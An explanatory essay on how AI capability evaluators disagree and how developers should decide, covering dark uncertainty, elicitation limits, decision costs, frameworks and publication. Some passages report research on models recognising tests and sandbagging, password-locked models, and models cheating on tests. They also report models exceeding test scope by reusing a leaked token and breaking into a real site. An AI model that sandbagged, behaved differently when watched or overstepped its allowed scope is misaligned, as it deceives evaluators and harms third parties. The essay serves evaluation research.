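Specialists in measurement have the same difficulty with quantities that are far simpler and less ambiguous than "hacking ability". *Titanic overconfidence* (Dixson, Pintar and colleagues, 2026) discusses how chipmakers measure lines about 13 nanometres wide. If a line's cross-section is a trapezoid, its width could mean the width at the top, at the bottom or some average. Two instruments can therefore report different widths and both be right.

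Fixing errors usually leaves some disagreement. Merkatas, Toman and colleagues (2019), in *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant*, compare 16 measurements of the gravitational constant, which sets the strength of gravity. At least six of the values were corrected after they were first published. One team had accidentally applied the same correction twice. Even with these corrections, the spread of the 16 values is 4.2 times the typical stated error. Merkatas and colleagues conclude that either the experiments measure different quantities or the stated errors leave something out.

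The mathematics scores for Llama show why evaluators should look for errors before they calculate disagreement. When the teams fixed a bug in Singapore's code, the standard deviation of the three institutes' scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9. The bug had caused most of the original spread, so it would have been wrong to treat the 3.4 points as structural uncertainty, a limit on how well institutes can measure arithmetic.

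### The random-effects model

When several teams have measured the same quantity, statisticians often describe the results with a random-effects model:

score = common value + pipeline effect + sampling error

For team j, this becomes

x_j = μ + λ_j + ε_j

Here μ is the common value, λ_j is the effect of team j's pipeline and ε_j is luck. The standard deviation of the pipeline effects, τ, describes how large they typically are and can be estimated from the spread of several teams' scores.

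Chemists use the term "dark uncertainty" for the part of the spread that the stated margins don't explain. In *Dark uncertainty*, Thompson and Ellison (2011) found that the errors analytical laboratories stated tended to be substantially smaller than the actual variation between laboratories. In a brief with the same title, the Analytical Methods Committee (2012) suggests that this happens because sources of error are easy to overlook and because people may unconsciously favour information that makes their errors look small. Dark uncertainty is slightly broader than structural uncertainty because it also includes mistakes that nobody has found yet.

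The model rests on several assumptions:

- All the teams are measuring the same quantity.
- The pipeline effects are independent of one another and scatter around zero, so that they tend to cancel.
- The stated margins describe the sampling errors correctly, and those errors are independent too.
- A difference of five points means the same anywhere on the scale.

AI evaluations break all of these assumptions to some extent, but the model still shows how much the published margins leave out.

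### Working through the reading scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that Llama scored 77.5 on the SQuAD reading test in Singapore's evaluation, 73.3 ± 0.4 in Britain's and 82.7 ± 0.3 in the United States'. Singapore gave no margin, so we will suppose it was 0.4, the same as Britain's. The quantity μ could be Llama's typical score with the prompts that competent evaluators write.

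The average of the three scores is 77.8. They differ from it by −0.3, −4.5 and +4.9 points, which gives a standard deviation of

√((0.3² + 4.5² + 4.9²) / 2) ≈ 4.7

That is more than ten times either published margin. Sampling error contributes almost nothing to it, so τ is also about 4.7.

The usual method, named after the statisticians DerSimonian and Laird, begins by testing whether luck could explain the spread. It calculates

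Q = Σ (x_j − x̄)² / u_j²

where u_j is team j's stated error and x̄ is an average that gives precise scores more weight. With three teams and no pipeline effects, Q should be about 2. Here it is about 369. The method then converts the excess into an estimate of τ, using a formula that Koepke, a statistician at NIST, sets out in a talk:

τ² = (Q − n + 1) / (S₁ − S₂/S₁)

In this formula n is the number of teams, S₁ is the sum of 1/u_j² and S₂ is the sum of 1/u_j⁴. For the reading scores,

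τ² = (369 − 2) / (23.6 − 201.6/23.6) ≈ 24.3

so τ is about 4.9 points, close to the simpler estimate.

Leaving out the pipeline effects makes the average look far more certain than it is:

| Assumption | Average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Luck is the only source of differences | 78.8 | 78.4 to 79.2 |
| Pipelines differ by an unknown amount | 77.8 | 66 to 90 |

The first interval contains none of the three scores it is meant to summarise. The calculation behind it also gives the American score 47% of the weight because its margin is slightly smaller, although that margin is unrelated to whether the American prompt was the best. When the calculation includes pipeline effects, each score gets about a third of the weight.

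Combining results can therefore produce a wider realistic margin than any single result has. Dixson and colleagues examined three measurements of one line, 12.9, 13.4 and 12.6 nanometres, each with a margin of 0.2 or 0.3. An industry roadmap had advised combining methods to reach a margin of 0.17. With a random-effects model, the combined margin was 0.8, up to five times as wide as a calculation without dark uncertainty would give.

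### How little three pipelines can establish

The estimate of τ is very uncertain. If the pipeline effects follow a bell curve, three scores with a standard deviation of 4.7 are compatible with a true τ from about 2.5 to 30 points. Ten pipelines with the same spread would narrow that range to 3.2 to 8.6 points. Koepke, Lafarge and colleagues (2020), in *NIST Consensus Builder User's Manual*, consider the DerSimonian-Laird method most suitable for ten or more results. They recommend a Bayesian version for fewer, but warn that its starting assumptions can then influence the answer.

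It is also hard to predict the next evaluator's result from three scores. On the same assumptions, the 95% range for a fourth institute's reading score runs from 54 to 101, though no score can exceed 100. Koepke and colleagues advise changing the scale when results lie near a natural limit, and in log-odds the range becomes 47 to 93. This range still assumes that the three prompts are a fair sample of what evaluators would write, but the institutes varied them partly to see how much the wording mattered.

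A consistency test is a weak safeguard with so few results. Dixson and colleagues found that their three measurements could pass such a test with only a quarter of the extra variance that the random-effects model estimated. An evaluator who widens the margins only until the scores no longer appear to conflict may therefore leave them much too narrow.

Shared tasks or data reduce the information further. Suppose four institutes test a model, and the pipeline effects have a standard deviation of 5 points. If the effects are independent, the average of the four scores has a standard error of 5/√4, or 2.5 points. Now suppose the institutes use the same tasks, and flaws in those tasks account for half the variance of the effects. Statisticians call this a correlation of ρ = 0.5. The effective number of independent results is

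n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6

and the standard error is 4.0 points. Adding institutes barely helps. A hundred of them with the same tasks would still be worth fewer than two independent ones.

The shared half of the error also never shows up as disagreement, because it moves all four scores together. Their standard deviation would be about 3.5 points instead of 5, so the institutes would look more consistent even though their average was less reliable. This is why Dixson and colleagues treat an estimate of dark uncertainty as a lower bound.

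Counting the participants can therefore overstate the number of independent results. Institutes from many countries took part in the fraud and privacy half of the third joint exercise, which Seah and colleagues describe, but Singapore ran the main tests, and most of the others checked the results in their own languages. The human reviewers could also see the verdicts of the models that had graded the same work. If those verdicts swayed some reviewers, the true disagreement between people and models was larger than the reported 23% and 28%.

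### Averages and highest scores

The random-effects model suits temperature records fairly well. A team's choices can make its warming trend too high or too low, so the errors of several independent teams may cancel, though they didn't in the early satellite and balloon records. In a capability test, weak elicitation, such as a poor prompt, a missing tool or a small budget, can hide an ability but can't create one, so it only pushes the score down.

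Suppose a model can solve 70% of a set of hacking tasks with the best software and a large budget. Three teams test it and get it to solve 40%, 55% and 65%. Their average is 53%, and adding a hundred more teams of similar skill would leave the average about the same. If a government worries about models that reach 60%, the average falls below that level even though one team has already seen the model exceed it.

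Chemists face this problem when they measure contaminants, such as industrial pollutants in river sediment or arsenic in oyster tissue. Some methods extract only part of the substance, so low results are more common than high ones. Koepke and colleagues, who give these examples, write that if all the results are too low, no statistical procedure that relies on the data alone can detect it. Elicitation is much like extraction, because the evaluator can report only the capabilities the method draws out.

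A more general argument also supports treating scores as lower bounds. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, analyses tests by asking which inputs a model and its evaluator can tell apart. A model that can't tell two inputs apart must answer both the same way, so an evaluator who can tell them apart will eventually notice. But if a model sees differences that its evaluator can't, it can ignore some of them and pass for a weaker model. Tests of behaviour can therefore establish a minimum for what a model can distinguish, but never a maximum. The proof assumes that the model knows how its evaluator perceives things, and it doesn't show that any current model hides its abilities this way.

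Taking the highest score instead of the average works if every error is a failure of elicitation, but some errors push scores up, as when a model cheats or has seen the answers in training. The highest score tends to come from the pipelines where this happened most. Evaluators also can't apply a standard discount for cheating, because the rate depends on the model. In its hacking tests, AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to attempt cheating more or less often.

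Luck also inflates the highest score. Suppose a model's true success rate is 40% with each of ten scaffolds. The evaluator tests each scaffold on its own sample of 100 tasks, so each score has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be 47.5%, which is 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. With twenty scaffolds, it would be about 49%. A model that many teams have tested will therefore tend to have a higher maximum score than an equally capable model that few have tested.

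Evaluators can remove most of these faults by reading the transcripts of the best run, rejecting any success that came from cheating, and then running the winning pipeline again on new, private tasks. If the score drops from 47% to 40%, the original lead was probably luck. The highest score left after these checks is a better estimate of what a capable attacker could get from the model than the average or the raw maximum.

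An average is still useful, for example for comparing two models tested with the same pipelines, because much of the shortfall cancels. Part of the shortfall remains if one model gains more from good software or a large budget, as newer models often do.

### Models that recognise a test

AI models, unlike the atmosphere, might behave differently when they are being measured, and the newest ones are fairly good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. They report AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

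This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they consider whether they are being tested during ordinary work or change their behaviour as a result. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that benchmarks of this ability measure different things that are only partly related.

Some recent evidence suggests that recognising a test affects behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a November study of models controlling simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But the model may have been more suspicious of blatantly dangerous requests, which it would have refused anyway. Suspicion also didn't always lead to caution. In one episode, a model reasoned that it might be expected to refuse, but it decided that the test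 "probably wants the pour done" and went ahead.

Experiments that change what a model believes about its situation are better evidence than such comparisons, but their results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several. In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, on open-weight reasoning models, doing so had at most a small effect on their answers. A model may also behave more safely because of what it learned about tests in training, without mentioning a test in its written reasoning, so reading that reasoning isn't enough to rule this out.

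Most of this research is about whether models behave more safely in tests. For dangerous capabilities, the corresponding worry is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. If a model sandbags whenever it recognises a test, scores will fall together for all the evaluators whose tests it recognises. The random-effects model can't detect that, because it uses only the differences between scores. If one team's tests are more realistic than another's, sandbagging would produce a gap between their scores, but the gap would look like any other pipeline effect.

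Evaluators may also withhold results when a model appears to recognise that it is being evaluated. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment for this reason. That was responsible, but if careful evaluators withhold doubtful results while others publish theirs, the published scores will come disproportionately from less careful evaluators.

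### What carries over from climate science

| Climate practice | Does it work for AI? | What evaluators would do |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on what to measure, as the ice-sheet teams did | Yes | Fix the question, model version and budget before comparing scores |
| Have several teams process the data independently | Yes | Have each team write its own tasks too, since shared tasks hide shared faults |
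| Keep outlying results unless someone finds a fault in them | Yes | Inspect the results that agree just as closely |
| Publish the data and code | With changes | Show hazardous tasks to a trusted outsider |
| Plant known errors and see whether the method finds them | With changes | Hide an ability in a model and see whether evaluators find it |
| Estimate an offset while two instruments overlap | With changes | Run several models through both pipelines, since the offset may differ by model |
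| Average the records | Rarely | Give the range and the highest score that survives checks |
| Reprocess the same record for decades | Rarely | Keep some open-weight models as permanent references |
| Assume that measuring doesn't change what is measured | No | Look for signs that the model recognised the test |

Reprocessing fails for AI models because developers replace them within months, whereas satellite teams have spent decades correcting their figures for the same years. By the time three evaluators have worked out why they disagree about a model, most people may be using its successor, and the developer may have withdrawn the original. Evaluators can still learn about their pipelines from reprocessing, which is useful because they will use many of the same methods on the next model. A few open-weight models could serve as fixed points, like the reference network that climate scientists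 wanted, because no developer can withdraw them. But they may be too weak to reveal how a pipeline affects results for the strongest models.

AI evaluators have an easier job in one respect, because they can rerun a model with one thing changed, whereas nobody can retake NOAA-9's measurements from 1987 with a better sensor.

### A reporting format

Evaluators could report their disagreements in a standard form. The figures in this example are invented.

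| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Share of simulated networks that an attacker with $1,000 per network could break into |
| Model | Released version, safeguards off |
| Scores with 95% statistical margins | Team A: 40% ± 10; Team B: 58% ± 10; Team C: 66% ± 9 |
| Range across pipelines | 40% to 66% |
| Highest score after checks | 63%, on new tasks and with cheating removed |
| Shared parts | B and C used the same tasks |
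| A's pipeline with one part from B | B's scaffold: 52%; B's tasks: 43%; B's grader: 41% |
| B's pipeline with one part from A | A's scaffold: 49%; A's tasks: 55%; A's grader: 57% |
| Hidden ability recovered | A: 40%; B: 70%; C: 80% |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | In 6% of transcripts |

The range should not have a label such as "95%", because three pipelines are too few to justify one. The individual scores should appear next to the range so readers can see whether one unusual pipeline accounts for most of the gap.

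The rows about swapped parts come from a crossed design, in which evaluators combine parts of different pipelines. A and B are 18 points apart. Giving A the scaffold that B used raises its score by 12 points, so the scaffold seems to explain most of the gap. Giving B the scaffold that A used lowers its score by 9 points. The two effects would be equal if the scaffold always mattered by the same amount, so the difference suggests that its effect depends on the rest of the pipeline. (It could also be luck, which is why each of these runs needs its own margin.)

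If two pipelines differ in five parts, testing every combination takes 2⁵, or 32, runs, and each additional part doubles that number. Swapping one part at a time in both directions takes only 12 runs, including the two original pipelines. This can miss effects that appear only when several parts change together, but it is much better than comparing two finished pipelines. Two additional runs on SQuAD, one with only the American instructions and one with only the step-by-step reasoning, would have shown how much of the 9-point gap each accounted for.

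Li and colleagues used a crossed design to find a fault in research on test recognition. Earlier studies had often used conversations from a mixture of models as examples of real use. The team had six models each judge conversations from all six. Every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most like real use. Which model was in the conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in the judgements, when it should have explained none, and could change the ranking of the judges. Models hardly favoured conversations from their own family. If each judge had seen only one model's conversations, the team could not have separated the effect of the judge from that of the model being judged.

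Two institutes should also run at least one identical configuration, because results can differ for a reason neither team has thought to list. Physicists at NIST spent ten years repeating a French measurement of the gravitational constant with the same kind of apparatus. To avoid steering the result towards the French value, the lead scientist had a colleague shift the data by a number that stayed secret until the analysis was finished. The result, published in April 2026, was 0.0235% below the French one, and the reason is still unknown. AI evaluators could similarly withhold the developer's published score from the people who decide which attempts count.

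### Testing the evaluators on hidden abilities

A crossed design explains why one pipeline scores higher than another, but not how far the best pipeline falls short. For that, evaluators need a model whose ability they already know. Developers can make one by training a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a secret password. Someone who knows the password measures the model's full ability, and evaluators who don't know it try to bring that ability out. Their result is

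share recovered = (evaluators' score − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

If the model solves 10% of tasks when locked and 60% when unlocked, and a team gets it to solve 45%, the team has recovered 35 of the 50 hidden percentage points, or 70%.

This is the AI version of Thorne's planted errors in weather station data. It also needs models that really are weak, to match his error-free dataset. Otherwise a team could do well by declaring that every model is hiding something. The teams shouldn't know which models are which. In December 2025, AISI published the results of a similar exercise, an auditing game that compared ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

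A team that recovers 80% of a planted ability can't just divide its next real score by 0.8. A password lock may be much easier to break than whatever a model would do to hide an ability on its own, and weak elicitation can miss abilities that no one has hidden. Mahran also shows that no behavioural test can detect a model that imitates a weaker one exactly. Evaluators can also examine the model's internals or disturb it, for example by adding random noise to its weights, the numbers set during training. Adding noise can make a sandbagging model reveal what it was hiding, but it requires access to the weights, which developers of closed models seldom give outsiders.

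## Deciding while evaluators disagree

Working out why two evaluators disagree can take weeks, and a developer usually has a release date to meet. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that could solve at least 50% of a certain kind of hacking task. The developer tests its new model and gets 32%. An outside group writes its own tasks of the same kind, uses its own scaffold and gets 56%. Each team used about 150 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Nobody has found a bug, and the developer has to decide whether to add the stronger safeguards.

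Four simple rules give two different answers:

| Rule | What the decision depends on | Add safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the developer | Its score, 32% | No |
| Average the results | 44% | No |
| Act on the highest credible result | 56% | Yes |
| Add safeguards until tests rule out the threshold | Whether 50% or more is still plausible | Yes |

### The case for each rule

Developers know their models best and can test them for as long as they like, while outsiders often have only days. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

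How far to trust the developer's judgement also depends on the capability. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind expects no other group to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it may use its own experience of how much its models speed up that research as evidence. But it accepts that attackers may put much more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than Google DeepMind puts into assessing the risk. By that reasoning, a developer's judgement deserves more trust on automated research than on hacking.

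Developers also make mistakes that lower scores. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step. It thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models' capabilities was low.

Averaging works best when errors are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. Weak elicitation only lowers scores, so the average tends to be too low, although Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders with too little time or information can overestimate a model as well as underestimate it. Averaging also gives more weight to whoever runs the most tests. If the developer ran two more versions of its own test and got 32% each time, the average would fall from 44% to 38%, although nobody had learned anything new about the outside result.

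The main argument for relying on the highest credible result is that a model without the capability can't succeed by accident, at least on a long task with no shortcuts. If the outside group's transcripts show that the model broke in without cheating, the developer's failed attempts don't disprove that it can. However, luck and undetected cheating push up the highest score. OpenAI also warns that tests of safeguards can overstate a problem if the testers have far more resources than a real attacker would.

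OpenAI followed something close to the last rule in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that after a few days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical threshold in hacking. Before finishing its tests, OpenAI tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal uses that did not yet meet the new requirements. The rule's main advantage is that it lets a developer act before testing is finished.

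The drawback is that evaluators may never be able to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that doing so for automated AI research was becoming "increasingly difficult" and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. Anthropic still judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That is a sensible use of the rule, because writing a report takes little work. If the safeguards were expensive, the developer might have to keep them in place for every later model because of a doubt no test could remove.

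### Comparing the expected losses

None of the four rules takes account of how much each kind of mistake would cost. Let C be the cost of adding safeguards that turn out to be needless, and L the loss from leaving out safeguards that were needed. The four possible outcomes have these costs:

| | Model is over the threshold | Model is under it |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards | 0 | C |
| Don't add them | L | 0 |

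(The top left cell is zero because L is the harm that the safeguards would have prevented minus what they would have cost.)

If p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, the expected loss is (1 − p)C with safeguards and pL without them. Safeguards are the better choice when

pL > (1 − p)C

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million in engineering, delay and lost customers. If the model is over the threshold, the safeguards reduce the chance of an attack causing $50 billion of harm by one percentage point, which prevents an expected $500 million of harm. L is then $450 million, and the developer should add safeguards if p is above 50/500, or 10%.

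The next step is to estimate p from the two scores, which average 44%, 6 points below the threshold. If luck were the only source of error, that average would have a standard error of 4/√2, or 2.8 points. If the errors also followed a bell curve and there were no other evidence about the model, the probability that the true figure is above 50% would be 1.7%, so the developer should not add safeguards.

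But luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 24 points, which is more than four times its standard error. A calculation that allows for structural uncertainty, like the random-effects model, estimates the error from the spread between the scores. With two scores, the standard error of the average is half the gap, or 12 points. The threshold is then only half a standard error from the average, and p is 31%.

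| Sources of error included | Standard error of the average | p | Expected loss without safeguards | Expected loss with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 2.8 points | 1.7% | $8 million | $49 million |
| Luck and differences between pipelines | 12 points | 31% | $139 million | $35 million |

The average is 44% in both rows, so the decision changes only because the uncertainty is wider. Any standard error above about 4.7 points would put p over 10%, so the exact width matters little. Two scores give a very poor estimate of spread, and allowing for this raises p to about 35%. If weak elicitation caused most of the gap, p should be higher still.

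If errors are equally likely in either direction, extra uncertainty moves p towards 50% but never past it. This raises p when the average is below the threshold and lowers it when the average is above. For severe harms L is normally larger than C, so the cutoff is under 50%. Extra uncertainty can then lead a developer to add safeguards, but never to remove them.

C and L are the hard part to choose. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If the attack in the example cost $200 billion, the cutoff would fall from 10% to 2.5%. But if the safeguards reduced the chance of a $50 billion attack by only 0.1 percentage points, they would prevent $50 million of expected harm, just enough to cover their cost, even if the model were certainly over the threshold.

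The answer also depends on whose losses count. A company that expected to pay for only 5% of the damage would gain at most $25 million from safeguards that cost it $50 million, so it would not add them even if it were certain the model was dangerous. This is a reason for someone other than the developer to set the cutoff, even if everyone trusts the developer's tests.

The calculation also defines "ruled out". In the example, tests rule out the threshold when they bring p below 10%. A developer that requires a lower p is implicitly claiming that the safeguards cost less, or that the harm is greater, than the example assumes.

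### When another test is worth the wait

The developer could also postpone its decision and run another test. With p at 31%, its best current choice is to add safeguards, which has an expected loss of about $35 million. A perfect test would reduce that loss to zero, so no test is worth a delay that costs more than about $35 million.

Real tests make mistakes, so suppose the new test gives the right verdict 90% of the time, whether the model is over or under the threshold. If it puts the model under the threshold, p falls to 4.8% and the developer can leave out the safeguards. If it puts the model over, p rises to about 80% and the developer adds them. Averaged over both outcomes, the expected loss is about $17 million, which is about $17 million less than without the test. If each week of delay costs $5 million, the test is worth doing if it takes three weeks but not four.

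Now suppose the test is right only 80% of the time. Even after a result below the threshold, p is still 10.1%, just above the cutoff, so the developer would add safeguards whatever the result. The test therefore has no value for this decision, although it would provide information about the model.

Running more tasks through the same pipeline often has the same problem. AISI has released optstop, a free tool that continues an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This can save a lot of computing, but a precise score from one pipeline does little to explain a 24-point gap between two. A better test would be to run the developer's model with the outside group's scaffold on new tasks, which could show whether the developer had failed to bring out the model's ability.

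The developer may not need to delay the release. It can release the model with the safeguards on, continue testing, and remove them if p drops below the cutoff. A mistake would then mean a few weeks of needless safeguards. This doesn't work for open-weight models because, as CAISI notes, users can get around their safeguards. For those models, the developer has to decide before the release.

### Whether the highest score rewards alarmists

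A common objection to acting on the highest result is that it gives alarmist evaluators too much power. An organisation that raises money by warning about AI could set up a very generous test, announce a frightening score and force every developer to respond. Honest evaluators could also raise false alarms by accident. If ten groups independently test a harmless model and each has a 5% chance of wrongly putting it over the threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

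Requiring a second group to reproduce any alarming result on new tasks solves most of this problem. If the second group's errors are independent of the first's, the chance of a confirmed false alarm falls to about 2.5%. The second group will also miss some real dangers, so the safeguards should stay on during replication.

High scores in hacking are also easier to check than low ones. An evaluator who reports that a model broke into a network can show each command it used, and other experts can see whether it cheated. A low score can't be checked this way, because the model may have failed due to its own limits or a poor scaffold. A developer that wanted a low score could get one by making little effort to help the model succeed, while an alarmist would have to fake a successful attack to get a high one.

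Commercial pressure currently favours low scores in most cases, because developers choose many of their outside testers and can refuse to work with them again. Paying evaluators the same fee whatever they find, and publishing how often other groups reproduce their results, would discourage them from overstating or understating what a model can do.

The objection is much stronger for biology, where a high estimate may rest on a small trial or the opinions of a few experts. In that case, using the estimate to update p makes more sense than letting the most worried panel decide.

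### What company frameworks and laws require

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. They receive any outside feedback available by then. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, have to approve only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

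Anthropic must commission an outside review if a model could automate AI research and the public version of its risk report leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review. Reviewers must state where they disagree and why, but the policy's rules on risk reports and governance contain no rule for how Anthropic must respond to disagreement or handle conflicting test scores. Anthropic sends reviewers the report only around the time it goes to the board, after the two executives have approved it. Anthropic hopes to have reviews finished earlier.

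Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its danger levels so that it has time to act before a model becomes dangerous. If a model reaches one, the company studies the model more closely and draws up a response. It reviews outside evaluations "as appropriate", but its procedure for assessing capabilities doesn't specify what happens if an outside score reaches an alert threshold and the company's own score doesn't. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls this version of the framework an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

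At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, with oversight from a board committee. Under the company's framework, if a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI should either find a way to overcome it or use a conservative upper bound for what the model can do. The same approach would suit other doubts about elicitation, including the one in the example.

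The Astra case shows how much room the framework leaves for interpretation. It requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical hacking ability until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work that didn't meet its new controls, and didn't explain why in its announcement. It may have thought those controls were adequate, or that being unable to rule out Critical did not trigger the same duty as reaching it.

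*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Phrases like "may consider" made it hard to predict what a company would do, and the frameworks often didn't make clear who had the final decision. Several companies have since revised their frameworks, so the scores may be out of date, but the current wording of Google DeepMind's framework shows that the problem remains.

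Laws increasingly build on these documents. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies can comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The Code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code does not specify what any of these involves.

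California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own. Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a violation. A company whose framework has no rule for conflicting results could probably ignore the outside result of 56% without breaking any specific promise.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a news site. Illinois's SB 315 will add annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Duties to publish, report and undergo audits don't by themselves settle which result should count when two tests disagree. An auditor who checks a developer against its own framework can't assess how it handled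 such a disagreement if the framework doesn't cover it. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of this kind about once a year, which checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

The simplest improvement would be for each framework to set a default for when evaluators disagree. For example, a developer could promise to apply the stronger safeguards whenever a credible outside result crosses a threshold, and to keep them until the two teams have explained why their results differ or a third team has settled the question. Under this rule, the developer would gain nothing by prolonging the disagreement.

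### Access to models and logs

The outside group needs more than its own results to explain the gap between 32% and 56%. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send prompts and read the output, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. At the middle, they also see some of the model's internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words, which can make scores less noisy. At the highest, they can examine the whole model and train it further. Each level also comes with more information about how the developer built and tested the model.

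Giving evaluators more access to a model increases the risk of leaks. Someone who can train a model further could remove its safeguards, and evaluators who work for several companies might carry secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms. They also want evaluators to keep access to a model after a newer one replaces it, so other groups can repeat the tests.

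One of Apollo's tests, which OpenAI describes in its playbook, shows why evaluators need to see a model's reasoning as well as its answers. Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release or cause OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge. The model answered correctly anyway, which suggested that it wasn't sandbagging. But in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples, its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment.

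OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks them to run at least one baseline in its coding software, Codex, which gives them a shared configuration for comparing results. But evaluators who used only Codex would all share its weaknesses, so they should also keep their own scaffolds. OpenAI wants each outside evaluator to state the claim it is testing, its budget and its checks for cheating. OpenAI's playbook has no procedure for handling a result that contradicts the company's own.

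### Agreeing on the steps before testing

Once the scores are known, each team has a reason to defend its choices. The developer in the example might argue that the outside group's token budget was unrealistic, but it would be hard to tell whether the developer would have objected to a score of 30%. Before testing, both teams should therefore agree on the model version, the largest budget a plausible attacker would have, and what counts as cheating. They should also agree to exchange logs if their results fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and name a third team to run the deciding test.

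Evaluators also need to agree on safety limits. OpenAI (2026) describes two tests in July that went wrong. In AISI's test, the agents had not been told exactly how they could use the internet, and GPT-5.6 Sol set up accounts with outside companies and reused an access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. In Irregular's test, the models were supposed to be offline but weren't. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a model broke into that site. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees with testers on scope, isolation, monitoring and when to stop. Such limits can also change scores, so each team in a dispute needs to know the other's limits.

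### Freedom to publish

A disagreement can influence the public only if people hear about it. METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review METR's GPT-5.6 Sol report for confidential material, not for unwelcome conclusions. METR was also free to publish anything based only on information that is now public. METR thinks it is reasonable for a developer to check for accidental leaks, and the arrangement seems to have worked well here. But an informal understanding offers little protection when a lot of money depends on the result. In the example, if the 56% relied on confidential details and the developer blocked its publication, the public would see only the 32%.

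Anthropic's policy gives reviewers more protection. They may not reveal confidential information, but Anthropic will not otherwise restrict what they publish, including complaints about how it treated them. Contracts for capability tests could go further and guarantee that evaluators can always publish whether their result was above or below the threshold, even if the details stay secret.

Governments can restrict publication too. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that CAISI was ordered to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. US Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House on 26 June to let CAISI publish where possible. His letter cites a Wall Street Journal story from the day before Hsiao's article, so the two accounts may well have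 the same origin and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

CAISI did not stop publishing altogether. NIST lists assessments of three Chinese models released after the reported order (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which came out in mid-August) and new guidance on testing. ABC News was therefore too broad when it said in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", though the same story reports that Congress began asking in August why safety reports had stopped appearing.

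The list has no assessment of a new American model since June. That is consistent with an order limited to American models, but it is weak evidence for such an order, because most of the individual models CAISI had publicly assessed before June were also Chinese.

A presidential order of 2 June, which Budd describes, could have a more lasting effect. It set up a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models and let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some secrecy makes sense because a detailed report could show attackers which model to use and how. But if the outside group in the example were a government agency working under these rules, even the developer might never learn that the group had scored its model at 56%.
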